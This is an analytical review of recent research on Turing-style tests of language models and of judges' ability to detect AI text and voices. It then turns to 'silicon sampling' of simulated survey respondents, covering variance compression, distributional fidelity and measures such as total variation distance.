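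Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, go further and argue that a machine should never score above 50% in a properly run experiment. This seems too strong, since interrogators with a mistaken idea of what people are like could prefer a machine even in a perfect experiment. Careless interrogators can't explain GPT-4.5's 73% win rate, because random guessing moves a win rate towards 50%. Careless human witnesses are a more plausible cause, since a bored person who types two-word replies could easily lose to the model. Rahimov and colleagues complain that, in an earlier release of the three-party experiment, nobody checked whether participants understood the rules or paid them a bonus for a correct identification, and that the same people had to switch between questioning and answering.

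In their own experiment, the human tester and the human responder both earned an extra 50 cents if the tester identified the AI. An off-the-shelf model passed a simple version of the test, a two-minute chat with one partner, but failed a stricter version that had two partners, five minutes, a quiz and the bonus. Because all of these conditions changed at once, it is unclear how much the bonus mattered. Jones and Bergen also list incentives among the things future tests should vary.

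### What the interrogators expected of a human

Turing imagined interrogators asking about poetry, chess and arithmetic. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most common reasons they gave for their verdicts were the witness's writing style (27%) and the flow of the conversation (23%), though some could say only that one witness felt right.

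Interrogators also had firm ideas about how AI behaves. Some judged ELIZA to be the human because it was sarcastic, and one said, "I don't think AI would be so rude". ELIZA won about as many games as GPT-4o, which was probably a far better conversationalist. GPT-4o's politeness and general knowledge may have been what people expected of a chatbot. One of the more accurate reasons for choosing a witness was that the witness didn't know something. A model in a Turing test must therefore hide much of what it knows, as Turing predicted for arithmetic.

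This helps to explain why the persona made so much difference. Without it, GPT-4.5's win rate fell from 73% to 36%. The persona didn't improve the model's knowledge or reasoning, so the extra 37 points must come from the character and its way of writing. Jones and Bergen argue against the idea that the models pass by using superficial tricks. They say superficial features might make a model fail but could not make it succeed, because to win, a model must seem more human than half the real people it meets. That argument would be stronger if the people used the same tricks. If interrogators decide mainly by style, someone who writes in an ordinary way may lose to a model that imitates the popular idea of a casual young person.

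The right comparison, which Jones and Bergen suggest but did not run, is to tell human witnesses to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. If these witnesses won 73% of games against people who weren't playing the character, the character would explain GPT-4.5's whole advantage. If they won 55%, most of the advantage would come from GPT-4.5 itself.

The persona may also have been easier to prefer on Prolific than among the students. The students were 21 on average, so many of the human witnesses they met probably wrote much as the persona did. The average age on Prolific was 39, so a slangy teenager would have stood out more. This fits the higher win rates on Prolific, but the Prolific interrogators were also worse at identifying every other AI witness, including ELIZA. They may have been poorer judges, or the students may have benefited from shared knowledge about campus life. Jones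 and Bergen found that the students were more accurate with all but one of the questioning strategies they compared.

They defend the persona by arguing that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a model with no prompt would fail trivially by admitting that it is an AI. This is fair, but it means that the system that passed was a model combined with a carefully chosen character. In the university's press release, Bergen says that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

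### Turing's rules, applied more strictly

Temtsin and colleagues obtained nearly the opposite result by following Turing's description more closely. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, they ran both of his games, one in which a man imitates a woman and one in which a computer imitates a human. They began with 42 trials of each and kept 37, discarding the rest mainly because participants had misunderstood their roles or OpenAI's servers had failed. After practising on a dummy chatbot, the interrogator sat alone with two laptops, one for each contestant. There was no time limit, and at the end the interrogator labelled one laptop "human" and the other "computer". The researchers excluded students of computer science and philosophy from the computer game because Turing had said in 1952 that the judges should not be experts on machines.

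The men fooled interrogators in 21 of 37 games (57%). The computer player was GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model that predates GPT-4.5. It fooled 1 interrogator in 37 (3%), far short of Turing's own benchmark.

Thirty-seven games is a small sample, but that isn't a good reason to doubt that result. The 95% interval for the computer's success rate runs from almost zero to about 14%, far below the men's interval of about 41% to 73%. The sample is too small, though, to support another conclusion that Temtsin and colleagues draw. Because the men's result didn't differ significantly from 50%, they propose that future tests could skip the man-and-woman game and use 50% as the benchmark. The same inference from a null result makes LLaMa-3.1's pass uncertain. On their data, the true benchmark could be as low as about 41% or as high as about 73%, and a model that fools people in half its games would pass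 at the lower benchmark and fail at the higher one.

The age of the model is a more serious objection. GPT-4-Turbo's failure doesn't show that a model from 2026 would fail, and Temtsin and colleagues accept that tests need repeating as the technology changes. The prompt was also a poor disguise by Jones and Bergen's standards. It gave GPT-4-Turbo the role of a Canterbury student who made frequent grammatical errors, but it also included instructions to use formal language, write at most two sentences per answer and ask few questions in return. Another instruction was to wait before answering, which a program that only writes text can't do by itself. Unless the software added a pause, the replies may have come suspiciously fast.

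The old model and poor prompt may not fully explain why GPT-4-Turbo won only 3% of its games in Canterbury. In the San Diego experiment, GPT-4o also lacked the slangy persona but won 21%. The two models are similar enough that this gap suggests the Canterbury interrogators were better at the task, perhaps because they had practised, sat in a supervised room and had as long as they liked.

Temtsin and colleagues emphasize the length of the games. Their games with the computer lasted 14 minutes on average, and only 4 of all 74 games ended within five minutes. But Jones and Bergen's interrogators had fifteen minutes in the third study, which is within the 14 to 23 minutes that Temtsin and colleagues recommend for tests that use the 50% benchmark, and they still couldn't reliably identify GPT-5 or LLaMa-3.1. Extra time may help interrogators a little. On Prolific, LLaMa-3.1's win rate was 65%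 in the five-minute games and 56% in the fifteen-minute ones, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%, although LLaMa-3.1's fall is small enough to be chance. In the Canterbury experiment, the length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator was right, but only one interrogator misidentified the computer, so the results varied too little to show much about the effect of time.

### Colloquial Finnish

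A test in Finland in May 2026 used a recent model, ChatGPT 5.2, and had no time limit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected the model to do worse in Finnish than other models had done in English, because models have seen much less Finnish text and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the formal written language. In earlier experiments of this kind, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in the country found it hard to pass as members of the Finnish majority.

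Thirty-six people completed the game, each acting as judge and respondent at the same time. A judge wrote a question, saw one answer from another participant and one from ChatGPT, and chose the one they thought was human. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict. Games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. To limit their own influence on the result, Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and had it write the prompt. The software also told ChatGPT how long the human's answer was, so that length wouldn't give it away. This removed a possible difference between the model and people, and may have made the model's task easier.

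Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen had announced in advance that the model would pass if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, so it passed. The judges were right in 52% of the 33 games they decided, but the 95% interval is about 34% to 69%. This includes 64%, the accuracy with which Jones and Bergen's interrogators identified GPT-4.5 without a persona, a system that didn't pass. The study also had no weaker system, such as ELIZA, to confirm that these judges could detect a machine at all.

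The judges' reasons for their verdicts are more informative. Sixteen judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human writer, in 23 of the 178 rounds of questions. They were right in 2 of those rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. In one round, a judge asked what advice the respondents would give their ten-year-old selves. One answer, in relaxed spoken Finnish, was not to worry so much about other people's opinions. The other was to exercise and to buy Bitcoin at 18. The judge thought a human wrote the first because it was missing a comma and used a colloquial verb form.

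Judges who look for colloquial language are using a rule that works on people, since language was the most reliable way to catch an outsider in earlier games with human impostors. ChatGPT had written itself a prompt for a Finn aged 18 to 35 who types fast on a phone, writes incomplete sentences and is sometimes inconsistent. The people who registered for the study were 37 on average, and many presumably wrote more carefully. ChatGPT had therefore come up with much the same persona as Jones and Bergen's without being given one, which suggests that newer models may be better at working out how to appear human than Bergen thought.

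Judges were wrong more often than right when they relied on language in any form. The reverse was true when they asked about memories, tastes and feelings, or tried to expose the known weaknesses of AI, though the second result was only borderline. The 17–16 score is therefore partly the sum of errors in opposite directions. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) distinguishes between answers that no observer could tell apart and answers that differ in ways the judge fails to use, and the Finnish answers evidently differed.

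## What the judges miss in AI text

A judge who can't tell a model from a person may have no evidence, or may have plenty and misread it, as the Finnish judges did with colloquial language.

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, designed an experiment that measures the evidence in the texts separately from how well judges use it. If a model's texts have the same distribution as people's, nothing in a text indicates its source and any judge can only guess. They call this a failure of encoding. If the texts differ but the judge overlooks the difference or draws the wrong conclusion from it, they call it a failure of readout. Either failure can produce a 50% result in a Turing test.

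### One story, two answers

The material came from Strange Stories, a psychological test in which characters lie, speak ironically or misunderstand each other, and the reader explains in their own words what a character meant or did. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, had already collected answers to eight such stories from 50 people and 15 sessions with GPT-4. Zhao and colleagues reused these, then gathered new answers from GPT-5 and another group of people.

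The researchers kept only fully correct answers, so that judges couldn't succeed by spotting mistakes. This removed a real difference between the sources, since 119 of GPT-4's 120 answers were correct, compared with 295 of the 400 human answers. Someone who saw whole batches of unfiltered answers could probably have recognised the model by its lack of errors.

The judges were 3,824 people from Prolific. Each read one story with two answers, one from a person and one from a model. Half of the judges had to pick the human's answer, and the other half had to pick the AI's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also acted as judges, each on pairs that included its own answers.

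Zhao and colleagues scored the judges by sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". It separates the ability to tell two things apart from a habit of giving one response. Suppose a judge says "the first one" 70% of the time, whatever the answers are. This judge is right in 70% of the cases where the correct choice comes first, but has no skill at all. The formula for d′ therefore uses two shares, converts each into a position on the bell curve (the function z, in standard deviations from the middle) and subtracts:

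d′ = z(share of "first" when the target is first) − z(share of "first" when the target is second)

The habitual judge says "first" 70% of the time whether that is right or wrong, so d′ is 0. A judge who says "first" 65% of the time when that is right and 35% of the time when it is wrong has a d′ of 0.385 − (−0.385) = 0.77. A negative d′ means the judge tends to choose the wrong answer.

| Judge | Source of the AI answers | d′ when picking the AI's answer | d′ when picking the human's answer |
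|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

For a judge who doesn't favour either position, people's scores correspond to being right about 75% and 71% of the time with GPT-4's answers, and about 65% and 55% with GPT-5's. The same conversion gives about 85% for GPT-5 as a judge, which is probably too low. Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ for each pair of answers from only eight judgements, with a correction that prevents infinite scores. With so few judgements, the correction keeps d′ below about 2.6, so GPT-5's average of 2 suggests it was right around 90% of the time.

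When a pair contains one human answer and one AI answer, finding either one identifies the other, so a judge who used all the evidence would do equally well at both tasks. People did worse when they looked for the human's answer than when they looked for the AI's, although the pairs were identical. They may have a clearer idea of how AI writes than of how other people write.

GPT-4 made a different mistake, tending to choose the longer answer whether it was asked to find the AI or the human. Its own answers were longer than people's, so this helped it find the AI but made it worse at finding the human. Reversing its choices in the human task would have given a d′ of 1.11, as good as people's.

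### How much evidence the answers contained

To measure how much evidence the answers gave of who wrote them, Zhao and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on twelve features, including length, typos, punctuation, repetition and conversational tone. For each pair, it predicted which answer was human from a weighted sum of the differences between the two answers on these features. It was right 98.3% of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5% for GPT-5 (95% interval 87.5% to 97.5%). GPT-5's answers were therefore closer to people's than GPT-4's, but their distribution was still clearly different. People scored low against GPT-5 mostly because they failed to use the evidence in the answers.

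The comparison is a little unfair to people. The classifier learned from labelled pairs, while each person judged one pair without practice. Its success shows that the text contains evidence of its source, but not that an ordinary reader should have found it. The classifier was also limited to twelve features that judges had mentioned in their explanations, and one with access to other cues might do even better. GPT-5, like the people, had no labelled examples from this experiment, yet it came close to the classifier. However, it was judging text from its own model and may be worse at recognising text from another company's.

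Length was the main sign that an answer came from GPT-4. GPT-5's answers were about as long as people's and differed mainly in their denser punctuation and fewer typos. Human judges still relied heavily on length, which no longer helped, and paid little attention to punctuation or typos, apparently because they were applying a rule that suited older chatbots. Judges who often used chatbots did look at punctuation and typos when asked to find the AI's answer. They did better on that task but had no advantage in finding the human's answer.

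Zhao and colleagues also scored how well the judges' stated reasons matched the features that predicted their choices, on a scale from −1 to 1. People judging GPT-4's answers scored about 0.63, and GPT-5 scored 0.30 as a judge. GPT-5 often named a feature that had influenced its choices but got the direction of the effect wrong. For example, it listed greater detail as a sign of AI, although more detailed answers made it more likely to choose "human". A researcher who wants to know why an AI judge reached its verdicts would do better to analyse the verdicts than to ask the judge for its reasons.

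### Nobody asked the models to sound human

GPT-4 and GPT-5 answered each question without being told to imitate a person. Zhao and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 came closer to human writing as a by-product of general improvement, which seems right. But this also means the 92.5% describes GPT-5's ordinary style, not how well it can imitate a person. Punctuation and typos are easy to change, and a short instruction might remove much of the evidence that the classifier used. In the San Diego study, giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its win rate to 73%.

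But a persona can fool human judges and still leave patterns that a classifier can detect. A model that always plays the same teenager doesn't reproduce the variety of a real population, and a classifier trained on many of its texts can learn the character's habits. Settling this would require repeating the experiment with GPT-5 instructed to imitate people, and training a new classifier on those answers.

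Research on social media gives some reason to expect that differences between human and AI text would remain. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) trained a classifier on equal numbers of human replies and AI replies meant to pass as human, and treated accuracy near 50% as successful imitation. It found systematic differences, the largest in emotion and style. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) instead had people judge Reddit discussions, some of them written by GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, and concluded that models can generate realistic ones. The two studies used different kinds of text, so they don't directly contradict each other, but reading only one would make the question seem more settled than it is.

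### Captions, colours and eye movements

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues compared human and machine judges on a much larger scale in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Nature Human Behaviour, October 2026). They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on three language tasks and three vision tasks. Then 1,916 people made 72,191 judgements. Each judge saw one answer at a time and said whether it came from a human or a machine. Half of the answers came from humans and half from machines. A manuscript version, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, gives results for each task.

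The table gives the average of two rates: the share of human answers that judges called human and the share of machine answers they called machine. Guessing gives 50%. The machine judges were simple classifiers trained on labelled answers.

| Task | People | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a picture | 56.5% | 77.5% |
| Saying the first word that comes to mind | 52.5% | Far better than people |
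| Conversation | 56.5% | 66% |
| Naming the main colour of a picture | 58% | Worse than people |
| Naming three objects in a picture | 58% | 81% |
| Moving the eyes over a picture | 56.5% | 79.5% |

Many of the AI systems were old, but newer ones were no easier for people to detect. When GPT-4o performed all six tasks, people's scores ranged from 44% to 56%.

The classifiers owed part of their lead to training. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues gave some people a practice round, telling them after each answer whether they were right, and retrained the classifiers on equally few examples. People then did better than the classifiers at picture descriptions and colours, and the two were about equal at conversation. The classifiers stayed ahead at word associations, objects and eye movements, where an answer gives a person little to interpret. Few people know what normal eye movements look like,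 and judges did little better than chance at recognising them, but a classifier can learn from examples how often people look at each part of a picture.

When the chatbot Blenderbot talked to another AI system, judges called the conversation human 67% of the time, compared with 64% for conversations between two people. Yet Blenderbot was the easiest chatbot for the classifier to detect, even though the classifier saw only single sentences and the judges read whole conversations. The judges were probably attending to whether the conversation made sense, which indicates little about how often particular words or phrases recur.

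People did much better when they could ask the questions themselves. In a live version of the conversation task, judges questioned a person and GPT-3.5 at the same time and identified the AI every time. GPT-3.5 sometimes refused to answer a question on the grounds that it was an AI. Judges made mistakes with a version of Llama 3 that lacked such safeguards, but they made fewer as the conversations got longer. A judge in a live test can look for evidence that a fixed text doesn't contain, which is one reason results from fixed texts may not apply to a full Turing test.

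### Voices

Machine judges are not always better than people. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 people talking with nine AI voice systems, and added scripts read by synthetic voices and conversations between two people. Listeners judged whether one speaker in each conversation was a human or a machine. They called the voice systems human in 7% to 31% of cases, and called real people human in 87% of English conversations and 70% of Chinese ones. The task may have been harder than usual, because the researchers dropped many human conversations with interruptions, which the voice systems couldn't imitate.

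On a test set of 430 recordings, people were right 72.8% of the time. Nine AI models that process audio averaged 45.3%, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 62.8%. Because 288 of the recordings contained a machine voice, a judge who always answered "machine" would have been right 67% of the time, more often than any of the nine models. If human and machine recordings count equally, people score 72% and the models average 49%, which is no better than guessing. Several models strongly favoured one answer. GPT-4o recognised 96% of the human recordings but also called nearly all the synthetic voices human.

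Li and colleagues trained their own judge, which first rated each conversation on 18 qualities, such as rhythm, stress, breathing sounds and excessive agreement, and then used the ratings to decide. It was right 96% of the time, and 93% of the time on synthetic voices, which were not in its training data. So the recordings contained the evidence, and the off-the-shelf models failed to use it, as people failed to use the evidence in GPT-5's text.

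Listeners who knew AI well were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those who knew it least. As with punctuation, judges get better with experience. A system that fools most people this year may therefore fool fewer later, even if the system doesn't change.

### What a verdict can prove

How much a judge's score says about two distributions can be worked out exactly. Call the probability that they have in common their overlap. It is 100% if the distributions are identical, and 0% if no text could come from both. Suppose a judge sees one text, equally likely to come from a person or a model. If the text is one that either source might produce, the best the judge can do is choose the likelier source, and the best possible success rate is

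1 − overlap / 2

No real judge can beat this limit on average, so a judge who is right in a share a of cases shows that the overlap is at most 2(1 − a). In the picture descriptions, people were right 56.5% of the time, which shows only that the overlap is at most 87%. The classifier was right 77.5% of the time, which shows that it is at most 45%. A judge who is right exactly 50% of the time puts no limit on the overlap, so even if every judge does no better than chance, the distributions could still be completely different.

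Passing a test shows that a model can substitute for a person with that judge, those questions and that much time. Sometimes that is all anyone needs to know. For example, a shop that wants its customers to feel they are chatting with a person cares about what customers notice, so differences in comma use that only a classifier would detect don't matter to it.

If judges can barely tell a model's answers from people's one pair at a time, that isn't enough for a researcher who wants to use the model's answers as data, because weak evidence adds up over many answers. A judge who is right about one pair 55% of the time, and whose errors are independent, would identify the source by majority vote over 100 pairs about 85% of the time. If the errors come from a mistaken rule, as with judges who still look for long answers, more pairs don't help, and the judge needs a better rule.

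A classifier that finds a difference also doesn't show that the difference matters. If GPT-5's explanations of the stories differ from people's only in punctuation, a psychologist who scores them as right or wrong will get the same scores. If they differ in how often they are wrong, the psychologist's results will be wrong too. The Strange Stories pairs were chosen so that no judge could see that difference. For the same reason, a classifier that separates simulated questionnaires from real ones is most useful when it also identifies which answers it used to tell them apart.

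## Simulated survey samples: the spread of answers to one question

When a researcher uses a model's answers as survey data, the answers need to split among the options in the same proportions as a population's, but they don't need to pass for a person's. This match in proportions is called distributional fidelity.

Argyle and colleagues (2023) introduced this use of models and named it "silicon sampling". They started with real respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of American voters. They turned each respondent's race, gender, age, party, church attendance and a few other details into a short first-person description, and added an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". Then they recorded how likely GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was to continue with each candidate's name.

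They argued that a model trained on text by many kinds of people contains many sets of opinions, and that a description of a person selects among them. They used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how accurately the links between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in different human groups. The method also corrects for the fact that people who write on the internet are not a representative sample. The share of a population that gives an answer is

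Σ (share of people with background B) × (probability of the answer, given B)

summed over all backgrounds. The first factor comes from a real survey, and the model supplies only the second.

GPT-3's simulated voters gave Mitt Romney 39.1% of the two-party vote in 2012, compared with 40.4% among the ANES respondents. They gave Donald Trump 43.2% in 2016, compared with 47.7%, and 47.2% in 2020, compared with 41.2%. The error was largest for 2020, the only one of the three elections held after GPT-3's training text ended. Argyle and colleagues also compared each simulated vote with the real person's vote. The correlation, measured with a method designed for two-way choices, was between 0.90 and 0.94 in all three elections. In a separate test on other survey questions, they expected only the overall distributions to agree and did not check individual answers.

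### How to build a silicon sample

Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, applied the method to Singapore with GPT-5.4, a much newer OpenAI model. They went through these steps:

1. They took a survey that publishes each person's answers. Theirs was the Singapore part of the World Values Survey, with 2,012 adults and fieldwork between 2017 and 2022.
2. They wrote a persona for each respondent from 14 details, including age, religion, ethnicity, education, job and the language spoken at home.
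3. They wrote a prompt that set the scene (it is 2020, and a researcher is visiting), gave the persona, and listed the questions with their numbered options.
4. They ran the prompt 30 times for each respondent, which produced 60,360 simulated respondents.
5. They compared the simulated answers to each of 27 questions with the real ones.

Researchers usually send the model one question, or a small group of questions, at a time. Lam and colleagues tried both this and sending the whole questionnaire at once. Sending it all at once halved the cost, from about $604 to $302, and the results were about as good.

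### Two measures of the match

The ratio of standard deviations is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the human answers. A ratio of 1 means equal spread, and a ratio below 1 means the simulated answers vary less than the human ones, which is called variance compression. Total variation distance compares the whole distributions. It is half the sum, over all answer options, of the absolute difference between the share of simulated respondents and the share of people who chose that option. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common.

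| Answer | People | Simulated respondents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree (3) | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Neither (2) | 45% | 80% | 35 points |
| Disagree (1) | 25% | 10% | 15 points |

The differences add up to 70 points, so the distance is 0.35, meaning that 35 of every 100 simulated respondents would have to change their answer to match the people. The averages are almost equal, 2.05 and 2.00, so a researcher who compared only averages would think the simulation excellent. The standard deviations are 0.74 and 0.45, a ratio of 0.60.

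The ratio of simulated to human spread doesn't detect a shift in the average, so it would still be 1 if every simulated respondent answered one point too high. Total variation distance ignores the order of the options, so replacing "agree" with "disagree" counts the same as replacing it with "neither".

### Good averages, too little spread

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 personas based on 7,530 ANES respondents and asked it to rate groups such as Muslims, Christians and the two main parties from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). For all 11 groups they could compare, the simulated average was within one standard deviation of the human average. This is a lenient test, because people's ratings vary so much that an average could be badly wrong and still pass. But ChatGPT also ranked the groups in largely the same order as people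 did.

The simulated answers varied much less than people's answers. One measure was the gap between a respondent's ratings of their own party and the other party. Its standard deviation was 31.4 points among people and 16.1 among simulated respondents, a ratio of about 0.51. The calculation used a single simulated answer per person, so averaging did not cause the smaller spread.

They showed how this could affect a study of whether hostility between the parties had grown since 2012. Researchers would need 129 people for an 80% chance of detecting the change based on the human data, and only 16 based on the simulated data. Part of this gap arose because ChatGPT also exaggerated the change, but the narrow spread alone would have cut the number needed from 129 to about 35.

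The results also changed when Bisbee and colleagues ran the same prompt in April 2023 and again in July, after OpenAI had updated the model. On average, a group with a rating of 20 in April got about 34 in July. They also regressed the ratings on respondents' characteristics, and 48% of the coefficients differed significantly between the simulated and human data. Nearly a third of those had opposite signs in the two datasets.

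The narrow spread has persisted since ChatGPT 3.5. In Singapore, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was on average 24% of the human one when Lam and colleagues sent the questions separately, and 23% when they sent them together. The simulated answers varied less than the human answers on all 27 questions. Their averages were typically about 0.4 human standard deviations from the human averages, a moderate error.

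On eight questions, GPT-5.4 gave practically the same answer for all 60,360 simulated respondents. For example, it always rated benefits fraud 1 (never justifiable) on a scale from 1 to 10, while the average among real Singaporeans was 2.51. Its answers came closest to the real spread on homosexuality, with 70% of that spread when the questions were asked separately. Lam and colleagues think the model recognised this as the one moral question on which Singapore is openly divided.

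Some of the missing spread may have come from careless answers. Real respondents' ratings of terrorism had a standard deviation of 1.12, close to the 1.11 that would result if 4.5% of them had picked a number at random and the rest had answered "never justifiable". A simulation that left out careless answers would be less humanlike in the strict sense, but perhaps more useful. Most of the disagreement about benefits fraud is probably real, because about a third of the sample would have to answer at random to raise the average to 2.51.

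Other recent studies found errors in the same direction. *Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (2026), a study of simulated consumers in marketing experiments, tested four model set-ups under three conditions. All twelve ratios were below 1, and those in the "zero-shot" condition, without added evidence, were all below 0.50. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reanalysed four sets of published simulations. In three of them, the median ratios were 0.49, 0.58 and 0.63. In the fourth, which contained GPT-3's answers from the original study by Argyle and colleagues, the median ratio was 0.99, though over only four questions.

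### Why one reply is not a random draw

Silicon sampling treats each reply as the answer of a person picked at random from everyone who fits the persona. A persona such as "54-year-old Republican nurse from Ohio" fits many people, and they disagree about taxes. If 70% of them oppose a tax and the researcher gives the model this persona 100 times, about 70 replies should oppose it.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 20 survey questions under each of five personas, repeating each question-persona pair 50 times. In 57% of the pairs, all 50 answers were identical. Real people are fairly consistent too, but this is a problem here because each persona stands for a whole group of people, and identical answers give every member of the group the same opinion.

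The failure does not depend on politics or personas. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of 200 attempts. When told to answer A with a 70% chance and B with a 30% chance, it answered A all 200 times.

The cause is how a model chooses a reply. The model scores each possible continuation, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly the scores affect the choice. If the scores of two options differ by g and the temperature is T, the odds of choosing the higher-scoring one are e^(g/T) to 1. A 70/30 split has odds of 7 to 3, so g/T must be about 0.85. In some of the tests, GPT-4o's scores differed by more than 14, which gives odds of over a million to one at a temperature of 1. Getting a 70/30 split would then take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2.

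Such large gaps come partly from training. A developer first trains a "base" model to predict text, then trains it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five distributions that they stated in the prompt. The average total variation distance was higher after instruction tuning, rising from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. For OLMo-2, whose developers released a version from each stage of training, it rose at every stage. More training on ordinary text, in this case for programming, did not cause a similar rise. Jang and colleagues suggest that training which rewards the single best answer teaches a model to repeat it.

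This may help explain GPT-3's ratio of 0.99, since GPT-3 dates from before OpenAI began tuning its models this way. But the prompts that produced GPT-3's answers also included the person's replies to other survey questions, which may matter as much.

Such information matters because the variance of people's answers is the variance between groups plus the variance within them. A model that always gives the true average answer for each persona loses all the variance within groups. The ratio of its standard deviation to people's is then the square root of the share of the variance that the persona explains. Ahn and colleagues cite research in which the usual persona details explained less than 10% of the variance in many tasks. In those tasks, the model's ratio would be below √0.10, or about 0.32. Singapore's 0.24 is not far below that.

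Giving the average answer is a sensible way to predict what one person will say, but it produces a poor sample. An example is the model that always answered yes to the question with a 60/40 split.

### Asking for the whole distribution

A model may be able to estimate a 70/30 split in people's answers even if it can't reproduce that split one reply at a time. Jang and colleagues took 100 five-option questions from Pew Research Center polls and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different personas. They also had it estimate, in a single reply and without personas, what percentage of the population would choose each option. The average distance from Pew's results was 0.46 for the personas and 0.22 for the single estimate.

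The distance was still 0.48 when the experimenters copied the personas' details from the people who had answered each Pew question, so poorly chosen personas do not explain it. Random variation explains little of it, since 100 people drawn at random from a population that divides evenly among five options would give a distance of about 0.08 on average. Even on the 25 questions where the single estimate was least accurate, it did better than the personas, with a distance of 0.34 against 0.49.

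An average distance of 0.22 is still large, since it means that 22 in every 100 answers are in the wrong place. The distance may be larger for new questions, because Pew publishes its results and GPT-4o may have seen some of them in its training text. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) also favours estimating the distribution first, but cites a review of 53 studies in which only one had controlled for this kind of leakage. An estimated distribution also contains no respondents, so it can't show how people combine their answers to different questions. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) found that simulated respondents get these combinations wrong too.

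For researchers who need separate respondents, Jang and colleagues propose varying the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36 at no extra cost. Any added variety would probably help a model that always gives the same answer, so they also checked whether the variety was realistic. The simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans followed the real gap more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68. Changes in spacing and punctuation had no effect.

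### Taiwan, where the models kept most of the spread

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result. Three models predicted how each of 1,206 people answered 14 questions in a Mandarin telephone survey conducted after Taiwan's January 2024 elections. The researchers compared the models with two statistical methods, a random forest (which combines many decision trees) and a logistic regression (a simpler formula). They trained both methods on about 960 respondents at a time and tested them on the rest. The table compares these results with the earlier ones.

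| Survey and method | Information about each person | Spread kept |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, GPT-5.4 (Lam and colleagues) | 14 personal details | 23–24% |
| Taiwan, logistic regression (Ku and colleagues) | 5 personal details | 38% |
| Taiwan, Gemma3 | 5 personal details and 28 answers | 67% |
| Taiwan, random forest | 5 personal details and 28 answers | 72% |
| Taiwan, Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss | 5 personal details and 28 answers | 84–85% |
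| United States, GPT-3 (Ahn and colleagues) | Answers to other questions | 99% |

The main difference between Singapore and Taiwan is probably how much was known about each person. Answers to 28 political questions reveal far more about someone than age and religion do, so predictions differ more from person to person. The statistical methods support this explanation, since the random forest, which had the 28 answers, kept nearly twice as much of the spread as the logistic regression, which didn't. But those two methods also work differently, so information may not explain the whole gap.

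Ku and colleagues also gave the models the whole population's distribution of answers to each question, the same distribution the experiment then used to check the models' answers. If a model is given the information that 30% of people chose an option, it can avoid producing a sample in which nobody chooses it. The Singapore prompt didn't include this information. Measuring how much of the 84–85% came from this help would require rerunning the Taiwan experiment without it.

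Ku and colleagues conclude that variance compression isn't only a problem of language models, since the random forest showed it too. This is right, because any method that looks for the most likely answer tends to narrow the spread, as the arithmetic above shows. But it also makes the random forest an easy baseline to beat on this measure, since it wasn't designed to reproduce a distribution. The random forest predicted 58.3% of individual answers exactly, compared with 52.1% for Qwen3.5 and 46.6% for always giving the most common answer, so some of the language models' extra spread was error.

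The ratio also varies widely between questions. For gpt-oss it was 0.32 on whether Taiwan would benefit from a strong leader who ignores parliament, and 1.24 on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China. On the second question, the simulated population was more divided than the real one, and the three models matched only 23% of individual answers on average. Averaging a ratio that is too low with one that is too high can give a number near 1 even though the spread is wrong on both questions.

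Ahn and colleagues found a similar problem in a version of GPT-4.1 that other researchers had trained further on people's survey answers. The extra training raised the ratio from 0.63 to 0.93, but it also moved the model's average answer to each question away from the human average, and the typical error grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale. A ratio near 1 is therefore a good sign only if the averages are also accurate.

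### Predicting European groups

In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) models groups, such as women over 65 in one country, instead of simulating individuals. He trained the model on more than 12 million published answer distributions for groups in about 40 countries. Given the national result for a new question, the model predicts how far a group's answers differ from it.

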